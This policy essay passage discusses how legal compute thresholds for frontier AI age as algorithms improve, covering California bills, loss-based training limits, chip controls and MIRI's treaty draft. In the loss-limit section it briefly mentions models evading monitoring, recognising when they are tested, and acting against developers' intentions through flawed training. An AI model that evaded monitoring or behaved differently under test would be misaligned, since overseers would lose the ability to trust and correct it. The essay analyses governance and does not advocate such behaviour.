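California considered a similar power and rejected it. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the state's Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. *SB 53* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) lists the removal of this power among the changes made in response to the bill's opponents. The opponents had a reasonable case, since the Attorney General enforces the law and would also have decided whom it covered. Instead, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and send recommendations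 to the legislature, with the first report due by 1 January 2027.

The law tells the department what to consider, as the California Department of Technology sets out in its call for public comments:

- thresholds in international standards and federal law, with a duty to align with a federal definition where that is consistent with the law's purposes
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
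- whether a developer can tell before training or release that the law will apply
- how simple that is to determine
- whether anyone other than the developer can verify it

The last three criteria all favour a FLOP count over a test of the finished model, for the same reasons that make a FLOP count attractive as a first filter. The department could still recommend such a test, because the law only requires it to consider the criteria, but they make a new number more likely than a new kind of measure.

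The main weakness of the Californian arrangement is that it is slow. The department's deadline for public comments was 1 June 2026. If the legislature acts on the report in 2027 and the change takes effect in January 2028, the comments will be 19 months old by then. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, it will have fallen about fivefold over that period. The legislature can also ignore the report.

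### Lowering the number

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed lowering California's threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. On 7 December, a few weeks before the department's first report was due, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill that would make this change. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, the bill would also place evaluators inside AI companies, strengthen enforcement and add runaway self-improvement by AI systems to the law's list of catastrophic risks. The speaker of the Assembly is a co-author, and Attorney General Rob Bonta, whose office lost its power over the definition in 2025, is formally sponsoring the bill.

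McCandlish's disclosure is the best argument for the change, since a threshold of 10^25 would cover at least some of the Claude models that fall below the present one. It would also match the EU's number, so developers wouldn't have to check their models against two thresholds, though the two laws count compute differently.

David Sacks, who advised the Trump administration on AI, objected on 30 November to a 10^25 FLOP threshold, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks argued that leading models use roughly 10^27 FLOP, about 100 times the threshold. He argued that the threshold would therefore cover smaller companies and independent developers, who would find compliance costs harder to absorb than Anthropic or OpenAI would.

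Four days later, McCandlish's disclosure made the factor of 100 look much less secure, because the Claude models below 10^26 FLOP used less than ten times the proposed threshold. Few independent developers are likely to reach 10^25 FLOP soon, which costs about $12 million in rented computing. A small company that did would face only the lighter duties under California's current revenue test.

But Sacks's objection will get stronger with time, because the price of a FLOP keeps falling. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that the number of models above 10^25 FLOP will more than double between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. Many of the additions will be well behind the frontier. A legislature that lowers the threshold to catch efficient frontier models will need some other way to exempt ordinary ones, and California has no procedure for that.

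Lowering the threshold once also helps for only about 27 months at the middle rate. A legislature could instead write into the law a schedule that lowers the threshold each year by the estimated gain in algorithmic efficiency, much as some tax thresholds rise with inflation. This would amount to setting the threshold in effective compute. The rate is hard to choose. The table starts from 10^25 FLOP and uses a low published estimate, a middle one and the rumoured rate inside AI companies.

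| Assumed gain per year | Threshold after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 6.7 × 10^24 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| 2.8× | 3.6 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 10× | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^22 |

After three years, the highest and lowest results differ by a factor of about 300. At the fastest rate, the threshold would by then have fallen below the 10^23 FLOP that the European Commission uses to decide whether a model is general-purpose. Nobody can measure algorithmic progress the way statisticians measure inflation, by checking prices in shops, and the companies with the best data would be subject to the resulting threshold.

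### A threshold relative to the largest models

Another way to avoid repeated revision is to define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. A law might cover every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute, so the threshold would rise as the largest run grew.

Relative thresholds are older than the AI laws. From 1984, the US and Japan kept a list of the ten or so fastest computers, which was a relative threshold of a kind because a machine's place on it depended on what else was for sale. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), which was not a statement of the main panel's views, called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete and suggested indexing them instead.

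The main advantage of a relative threshold is that it gives regulators a steady workload. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 14 and 16 models a year would fall within a factor of ten of the largest training run from 2025 to 2028. The number of models above any fixed threshold grows faster every year. A relative threshold also stops covering models as they fall behind the largest training run, which would answer much of Sacks's objection.

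A relative threshold, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run, ignores how dangerous the models it covers are. Suppose the largest run grows fourfold a year, as Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024, while the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months. A capability that first appears in the largest model would fall below the relative threshold in about 11 months. If the threshold were instead fixed at a tenth of that first run, it would cover the capability for about 27 months. A relative threshold therefore suits a regulator who wants to spot new dangers early and expects others to deal with known ones once they spread. It is poorly suited to tracking a particular capability, such as help with biological weapons.

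Secrecy is a practical obstacle, because a company planning a training run would need to know how much compute its rivals' largest runs had used, and even specialists have overestimated Anthropic's. A regulator could collect the totals in confidence and publish one figure each year, so that companies would at least know whether the threshold covered them. But if one developer then trained an enormous model, the next year's figure could exempt most of its competitors, including any that had reached the same capability with less compute.

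The laws that use fixed numbers already have relative aims. The EU defines "high impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, and California's Department of Technology must recommend a definition that applies to models "at the frontier". The department could reasonably recommend a higher number if the frontier comes to mean the largest training runs, but the disclosure about Claude supports a lower one if it means the most capable models.

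### A test of the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose that frontier AI rules should apply to companies instead of models. They suggest spending on AI research and development as one possible trigger. A company that spent more than a set amount would have duties covering its AI work as a whole, including unreleased models.

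A threshold based on a company's annual spending avoids most of the accounting problems of a FLOP count. Nobody has to decide how much of a teacher model's compute belongs to each student, or whether generating synthetic data counts as training, because the company pays for all of it. Efficiency gains don't take a developer below the threshold unless it also cuts its budget, and leading developers have been raising theirs. If the threshold were, say, $1 billion a year, Anthropic would qualify many times over on its compute spending alone, however few FLOP each Claude model took.

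California already tests companies by revenue, but its law also requires a developer to meet the compute threshold. Requiring both tests can only shrink the group that has the duties. If a law instead covered developers that met either a compute test or a research-spending test, it would include a company that spends heavily on research even if all its models stayed below 10^26 FLOP. A spending test would also cover a well-funded start-up with few sales, which California's revenue test leaves with only the lighter duties.

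The spending test would obviously miss a dangerous model from a company that spends too little to meet it. Companies could also dispute which costs count as AI research, or split their work among affiliates, although tax and competition authorities have long experience with both. Evidence from 2026 suggests that the test is better than a FLOP threshold at covering new capabilities when they first appear, but it is worse once they spread, because a FLOP threshold at least covers small companies that train large models.

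A second Californian bill introduced on 7 December, SB 27, goes further and would limit what leading companies may do. As Mowshowitz describes it, the bill would cap the share of a company's compute that goes into AI research and development, require minimum spending on safety and security, and impose a delay before a company uses a new model for such research. A cap on a share doesn't become outdated as total compute grows, but it doesn't stop the permitted share from becoming more productive. The bill also lets the government change its limits over time.

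### Limits based on pretraining loss

All the tests so far measure what goes into a model. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers use something closer to the result. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes in full the passage where Pachocki calls for "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would agree not to cross each limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

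These limits would restrict training itself, so they would be much more demanding than the reporting duties in the AI laws. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities when loss on OpenAI's test reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, where a model typically assigns the correct next token a probability of about 50%. OpenAI's breakthrough in mathematics came at a loss of 0.76. At the rate METR measured for 2026, OpenAI would take five or six months to get from there to the range Pachocki gives.

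A loss threshold already accounts for algorithmic progress in pretraining. If a developer finds a method that halves the compute needed to reach a given loss, its FLOP total falls but the loss at which it has to stop stays the same. A commentator quoted by Mowshowitz calls loss a better basis for limits than compute for this reason. A developer can also forecast loss before training and monitor it during the run, so it can stop in time, which tests of a finished model don't allow.

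Comparing companies takes some care, because each cuts text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its loss per token is lower and its models would seem closer to any limit. The correction is simple arithmetic:

loss per character = loss per token × number of tokens / number of characters

Suppose one company cuts a passage of 1,000 characters into 250 tokens and has a loss of 0.80 per token, while another cuts it into 320 tokens and has a loss of 0.65. The second company's model is slightly worse, with a loss per character of 0.208 against 0.200, even though its loss per token is much lower. In reply to Davidmanheim's point, OpenAI staff said that such adjustments were not hard and that their company had not made a specific proposal. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as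 a pacing proposal*, agree that a competent third party could fairly easily build a shared test set.

### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but argued on 4 December that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. His best evidence is that models with nearly the same loss can differ greatly in capability, as GPT-4o and o3 do. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index:

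| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with almost identical losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a rough minimum for a model's capability but no maximum. Low loss is therefore good evidence that a model is capable, but a model with high loss may still be too capable to ignore.

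He also thinks developers could evade a limit with almost no downside. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report by the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, he argues that they could change training to make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to every token containing a Z, and since loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, its loss on ordinary text would be infinite.

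An auditor would notice a missing letter. Subtler changes would be harder to judge, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once, which a company might do for good reasons. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly retrain the model to bring out any ability the developer had hidden. Companies have little reason to manipulate loss while it is only a research measure, so its good record so far doesn't show how reliable it would be as a limit.

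Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against their developers' intentions. Anthropic trains and scores its models on thousands of practice tasks, called reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. This objection is stronger than the possibility of evasion because it would apply even to companies that followed the rule honestly.

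Companies would also keep improving their algorithms while they waited. Larsen and colleagues call the resulting stock of unused methods an overhang. If a developer abandoned the limit, or the standard was relaxed, the developer could apply all those methods at once and return to near the original trend. A thief or rival who obtained the methods could use them immediately. Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would help, because it would delay new capabilities and give companies a first shared standard to amend. They would like it much more if it also restricted research on pretraining algorithms. Zach Stein-Perlman, who commented on Davidmanheim's post, is more sceptical and would rather cap the compute that companies use.

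Kaplan would supplement loss with three other measures: the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These cover much of what loss misses, but a company can measure the first only once the model exists. By then someone could steal the model, or the company could already be using it internally. Amodei has proposed that companies wait a set number of days after training before they use such a model for AI research, which would leave time for tests. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising when someone is testing them, which would make any score based on their behaviour less reliable. Loss on a held-out text is harder for a model to manipulate, so it may be worth keeping alongside the other measures.

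Someone independent would have to check these measures, because outsiders have no access to a company's unreleased models. Pachocki did not say who should enforce his limits. Kaplan proposes auditors who work inside the companies, which AB 1 would make law in California.

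## Whether chips can remain a chokepoint

A government that struggles to keep a legal threshold current could try to control the chips instead. Anyone can copy data, algorithms or a finished model at almost no cost, but advanced AI chips are physical objects that very few companies can make. That makes them AI's nearest counterpart to fissile material. However, better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a developer needs, which weakens the chokepoint.

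### Few suppliers and large buildings

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues set out the case for controlling chips. Large clusters need conspicuous buildings, sellers can refuse to supply chips, and officials can count chips and look up their speed. The supply chain is also unusually concentrated. Nvidia has more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre AI chips, according to figures they cite, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the most advanced ones. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop and are made only by the Dutch company ASML.

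Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, identify further chokepoints in the chip supply chain. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. They think only two or three plants run the TSMC process used for most AI chips, and that two or three companies dominate the market for the fast memory those chips use. Nuclear equipment has more suppliers. Sastry and colleagues cite a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls.

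Controls on AI chips also need not restrict ordinary electronics. Data-centre AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022.

The largest AI clusters are hard to miss. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), they have more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars and use as much power as a medium-sized city. The Carnegie Endowment reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025. But the public inventory is far from complete. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* draws on public data for more than 500 systems, which it estimates held only 10–20% of existing capacity. Governments can learn more from sales records, inspections and satellites, but the radiation detectors that help them find nuclear material at a border don't work on chips.

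AI Frontiers accepts that chips are AI's closest equivalent to fissile material but denies that governments can keep them from anyone determined to get them. It points to reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China and expects Chinese companies to eventually learn to make their own. It also argues that states will have less need for restricted chips if open models slightly behind the frontier are good enough for most commercial, criminal and military purposes.

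The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argues that export controls have worked, crediting them with preserving an estimated fivefold American lead over China in AI supercomputing capacity. Both accounts could be right, because the lead could be real but temporary. If the compute needed for a capability halves every eight months, a fivefold lead amounts to about 19 months, assuming that both countries have equally good methods. Sastry and colleagues similarly write that controls on compute may affect when others get a capability but not whether they do. AI Frontiers also accepts that controls give governments time, so the practical disagreement is over what governments can do with it.

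### A significant quantity of chips

The IAEA's significant quantity is a mass of material. A chip-based version would have to be a number of chips that can train some dangerous model within a set time:

chips needed = training compute / (speed per chip × utilisation × time)

Performing 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would take the 32,000 H100s calculated earlier. At the price Scher and colleagues give, about $500,000 for 16 chips, they would cost about $1 billion.

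The time limit is a weakness of this measure. A developer with 4,000 H100s can reach 10^26 FLOP in two years if nothing interrupts the run, whereas a state with one kilogram of plutonium can't make up for the missing material by waiting. Chips are like centrifuges in that both have a rate of output, and a small centrifuge plant can produce as much as a large one if it runs for long enough.

The number of chips needed also falls as algorithms improve. The table starts from 32,000 chips and shows how long it takes before a smaller cluster is enough, at the three halving times used earlier. The comments on detection come from Scher and colleagues.

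| Cluster size | Hardware cost | Can governments find it? | 16-month halving | 8-month halving | 4-month halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | $310 million | Probably fairly easily | 2.2 years | 1.1 years | 0.6 years |
| 1,000 | $31 million | Unclear | 6.7 years | 3.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 100 | $3 million | Quite difficult below this size | 11 years | 5.5 years | 2.8 years |
| 16 | $500,000 | Likely to be challenging | 15 years | 7.3 years | 3.7 years |

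Nobody knows whether 10^26 FLOP is the right starting point for any particular danger, and the later steps should take longer than the table shows, because many new methods help less in small runs. But the number of chips needed is clearly falling. While a dangerous model needs 32,000 chips, a government can do most of its monitoring by watching a few factories and the largest orders. At 1,000 chips, a buyer could assemble a cluster from smuggled batches or many modest purchases, so inspectors would have to know what is inside each data centre. A hundred H100s draw about 140 kilowatts, not much more than the small centrifuge plant that Miller described, and would fit in an ordinary commercial building.

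Chips also improve, so a given number of H100-equivalents needs fewer machines and less electricity each year. This makes a cluster easier to hide, even without better algorithms.

### A treaty that restricts research

Proposals for an international cap on compute date back to at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* drafted a moratorium on dangerous AI development that borrowed from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The draft by Scher and colleagues is much more detailed, and they designed it around the problem of falling compute requirements.

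Under the proposed agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of California's threshold. Developers would need approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and inspectors would be present. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of existing models. Owners would have to place any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a registered facility, where inspectors could check how the chips were being used.

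The limit on cluster size makes the upper limit on training runs harder to break. At 50% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. Someone with an unregistered cluster could therefore reach the lower training limit quickly but would find the upper one impractical. Few individuals own 16 H100s.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of three each year, so inspectors would have to monitor clusters a third as large each year to keep the same protection. At that rate, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

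Scher and colleagues propose restricting the research itself. The agreement would cover work on more efficient training, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips. Approved runs could use only whitelisted techniques, so inspectors who found an unfamiliar method would know that someone had done forbidden research. Officials would also interview researchers and track where they worked. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They cite American law on nuclear secrets, which restricts certain information from the moment someone creates it, even outside government.

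The agreement also has a faster way to change its numbers than any of the AI laws. If delay would create a security risk, the head of its technical body could lower a threshold or reduce the permitted cluster size immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China approved it.

Restricting research is the only direct way to slow the fall in compute requirements, but it is also the hardest part of the agreement to verify. Unlike chips, which inspectors can count, a better training method can be worked out on paper and kept private. Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea, and they accept that governments do not yet have the political will for the agreement.

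Delay also weakens the proposed limit. The limit of 10^24 FLOP is slightly below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. At the rate of progress the proposal assumes, a developer could have matched DeepSeek-V3 with 10^24 FLOP by August 2026. The limit would still stop the training of much stronger models, but the intended margin below DeepSeek-V3 is gone. It also would not remove the 50 to 100 models that had already exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of which anyone can download.

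### Plan A and the margin over secret projects

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a different proposal called Plan A in July 2026. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes it as an arms control deal in which the United States and China jointly regulate frontier AI so that neither has to fear the other is racing ahead. The two countries would slow algorithmic research but publish its results, and would let the amount of monitored compute keep growing. A secret project could copy the published algorithms but would have far fewer chips than the monitored developers.

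The plan therefore depends on how many chips escape monitoring. The AI Futures Project estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the agreement, it could secretly hold 0.1% to 1.4% (80% interval) of the world's AI compute at the start, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that American officials carry out the plan competently.

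The top of that range is not far above the 0.5–1% measurement error that Cochran estimated for reprocessing plants. At a pilot plant, that error amounts to no more than one SQ of plutonium. Because the chip stock is so large, a similar percentage of it leaves many SQs unaccounted for. The AI Futures Project's median estimate for a secret project is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of detection. That is 47 times the 32,000 chips calculated above, and at 40% utilisation that many chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in about two days.

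On 5 December 2026, the day after Anthropic's disclosure about its training totals, the commenter backslashN argued that the news looked very bad for agreements based on verifying compute. If frontier models need so little compute, backslashN reasoned, unmonitored clusters might soon become dangerous or might already be. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that secret projects would be easier than the AI Futures Project had assumed, so the slowdown could not last as long.

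Nesov replied that whether chips can remain a chokepoint depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. Suppose Anthropic used 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5.0 and has since found methods that are three times as efficient. A developer with those methods would still need 10^26 FLOP to match Fable 5.0, and more to match its successor, Fable 5.2.

A small group could not reach Nesov's figure, but the secret project that the AI Futures Project has in mind could reach 10^26 FLOP in days. The disclosure matters to Plan A because it affects how long the slowdown can last. Better algorithms help monitored and secret developers alike, so they don't change the ratio between them. But under Plan A the monitored developers deliberately hold back, and they can do so only until a secret project can build something dangerous. If the AI Futures Project overestimated the compute behind frontier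 models by a factor of three, as Nesov apparently did for some Claude models, that date would come about 13 months earlier, assuming the compute required halves every eight months. Plan A is meant to slow algorithmic progress, so under the plan the same error would shorten the slowdown by even more. It is unclear whether the AI Futures Project made such an error.

Davidson has criticised Plan A for a different risk, which he calls "dry tinder". If the agreement collapsed, companies could immediately use all the additional monitored compute to make AI more capable. A follow-up post from the AI Futures Project, *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, raises the possibility of limiting chips instead of algorithms. That would leave less compute to redirect and might be easier to enforce, but the monitored developers would have a smaller lead over a secret project.

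### Whether fewer chips would slow algorithmic progress

Researchers need chips to test new algorithms. If they need a great many, a cap on compute would also slow the algorithmic progress that makes the cap less effective over time, and governments might not have to restrict research directly.

Barnett (2025) tested this idea in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two prominent open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the operations used in all the experiments in the paper that introduced it, and recorded the speed of the hardware. The table gives four of his examples, with the hardware converted into H100-equivalents.

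| Innovation | What it does | Operations in the experiments | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Cuts text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 0.02 H100s |
| Transformer (2017) | Processes a passage's tokens in parallel | 4 × 10^19 | 0.09 |
| ZeRO (2020) | Spreads the memory needed for training across many chips | Negligible | 51 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up part of the transformer without changing its result | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.6 |

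The transformer changed the field, yet a single H100 could repeat all the experiments in the original paper in about 28 hours. A quarter of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations. Many of these, like ZeRO, performed the same calculation more efficiently, so researchers could show that they worked without training a full model. The researchers still needed enough hardware to test them at scale.

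Barnett then counted how many innovations would have been possible under various compute caps. About half would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, and about half under a cap of eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states. Barnett also helped write MIRI's draft agreement, which includes restrictions on research meant to slow algorithmic progress where a cap on chips cannot.

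He acknowledges that his method leaves out much of the work. Papers describe the experiments that succeeded, and he did not count the failed ones or the later, larger tests that convince a company to use a method in an expensive run. He also could not see what OpenAI, Google or Anthropic had developed in secret. But researchers with few chips would probably use them more carefully, so the published totals may exceed what was necessary.

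The compute used to develop new methods is also rising, and it grew about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that used a significant number of operations. If that continues to 2028, the median innovation will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress, although they would be 10 to 100 times lower than what developers used for frontier models in 2025.

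Company spending suggests that published papers show only a small part of the cost. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Half of that would pay for about 35 training runs of 10^26 FLOP at the $125 million used earlier. Most of the year's Claude models took less compute than one such run, so much of the research budget must have gone to experiments, generated data, internal use and unreleased models. Anthropic would be unlikely to spend this much if eight H100s were enough, though with so much compute it may also waste some.

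Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) go further and model algorithmic progress as a result of investment in compute. The length of the tasks that AI agents can complete grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025, as did compute. In their model the two must grow in proportion, so a slowdown in compute would also slow the agents' progress. They call their experimental evidence limited. The model also rules out AI systems driving rapid algorithmic progress without more chips, which is close to what McCandlish expects.

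Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose to use whatever dependence AI progress has on compute. Companies would log every job on their chips, sort the jobs by purpose and have an auditor check the totals. They would then cap the share of compute that goes to making AI more capable, including experiments on algorithms. In the paper's example, a company uses 64% of its compute this way. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay runaway AI-driven research by a year. They consider a year too short to make AI safe and would use it to negotiate a more durable arrangement, such as Plan A or MIRI's agreement.

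Chips also remain necessary for using models at scale. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent more than 20 times as much on compute in the third quarter of 2026 as in all of 2023. A group with 100 hidden chips might eventually train a capable model, but it could not serve millions of users or run a very large team of agents. This limit protects against dangers that require many copies of a model, such as a mass cyberattack campaign, but it helps much less with a biological weapon, since the designer might need only a few useful answers.

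### Whether training has a physical floor

Physics sets a minimum for the plutonium in a weapon. If a dangerous AI capability also had a known minimum of training compute, a regulator could set a permanent threshold there. Physics does set a minimum for the energy a chip uses per operation, but it doesn't determine how many operations a capability requires.

The human brain is the usual reference point. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second are enough to match what a brain does. One of his main methods gave a range of 10^13 to 10^17. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain that learns from birth to the age of 30 performs about 10^24 operations, with a range of 10^22 to 10^26. The central figure equals MIRI's proposed limit for training, and the top of the range equals California's threshold.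 320 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in 90 days.

This estimate is weak evidence for a minimum. Its range covers a factor of 10,000, which equals almost nine years of algorithmic progress if the compute needed halves every eight months. It also depends on which of the brain's electrical and chemical processes count as computation.

A brain also starts with structure and instincts that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, estimated that all nervous systems performed about 10^41 operations in that time. Leaving this out may understate how much computation a machine without a similar inheritance needs to learn. But evolution's work is more like research than a training run. Once someone has found a good learning method, others can use it without repeating the search, and a compute threshold covers only the training.

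Even an exact figure for the brain's computation would show only that this amount is enough, and less might also be enough. Scher and colleagues note that people learn from far less data than AI models do, which they take as a sign that much more efficient algorithms exist. Someone who hears 20,000 words a day has heard about 150 million by the age of 20, while large language models train on trillions. This comparison exaggerates the gap because people also learn from sight, touch and experiment, but it gives no reason to think that current methods are near a limit.

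A model could also be dangerous without matching a person in everything, such as controlling a body, recognising faces or bringing up children. AlphaFold, a specialised model, needed only a small fraction of 10^24 FLOP. Each dangerous capability could have its own minimum compute requirement, and some of these may be well below what governments could monitor.
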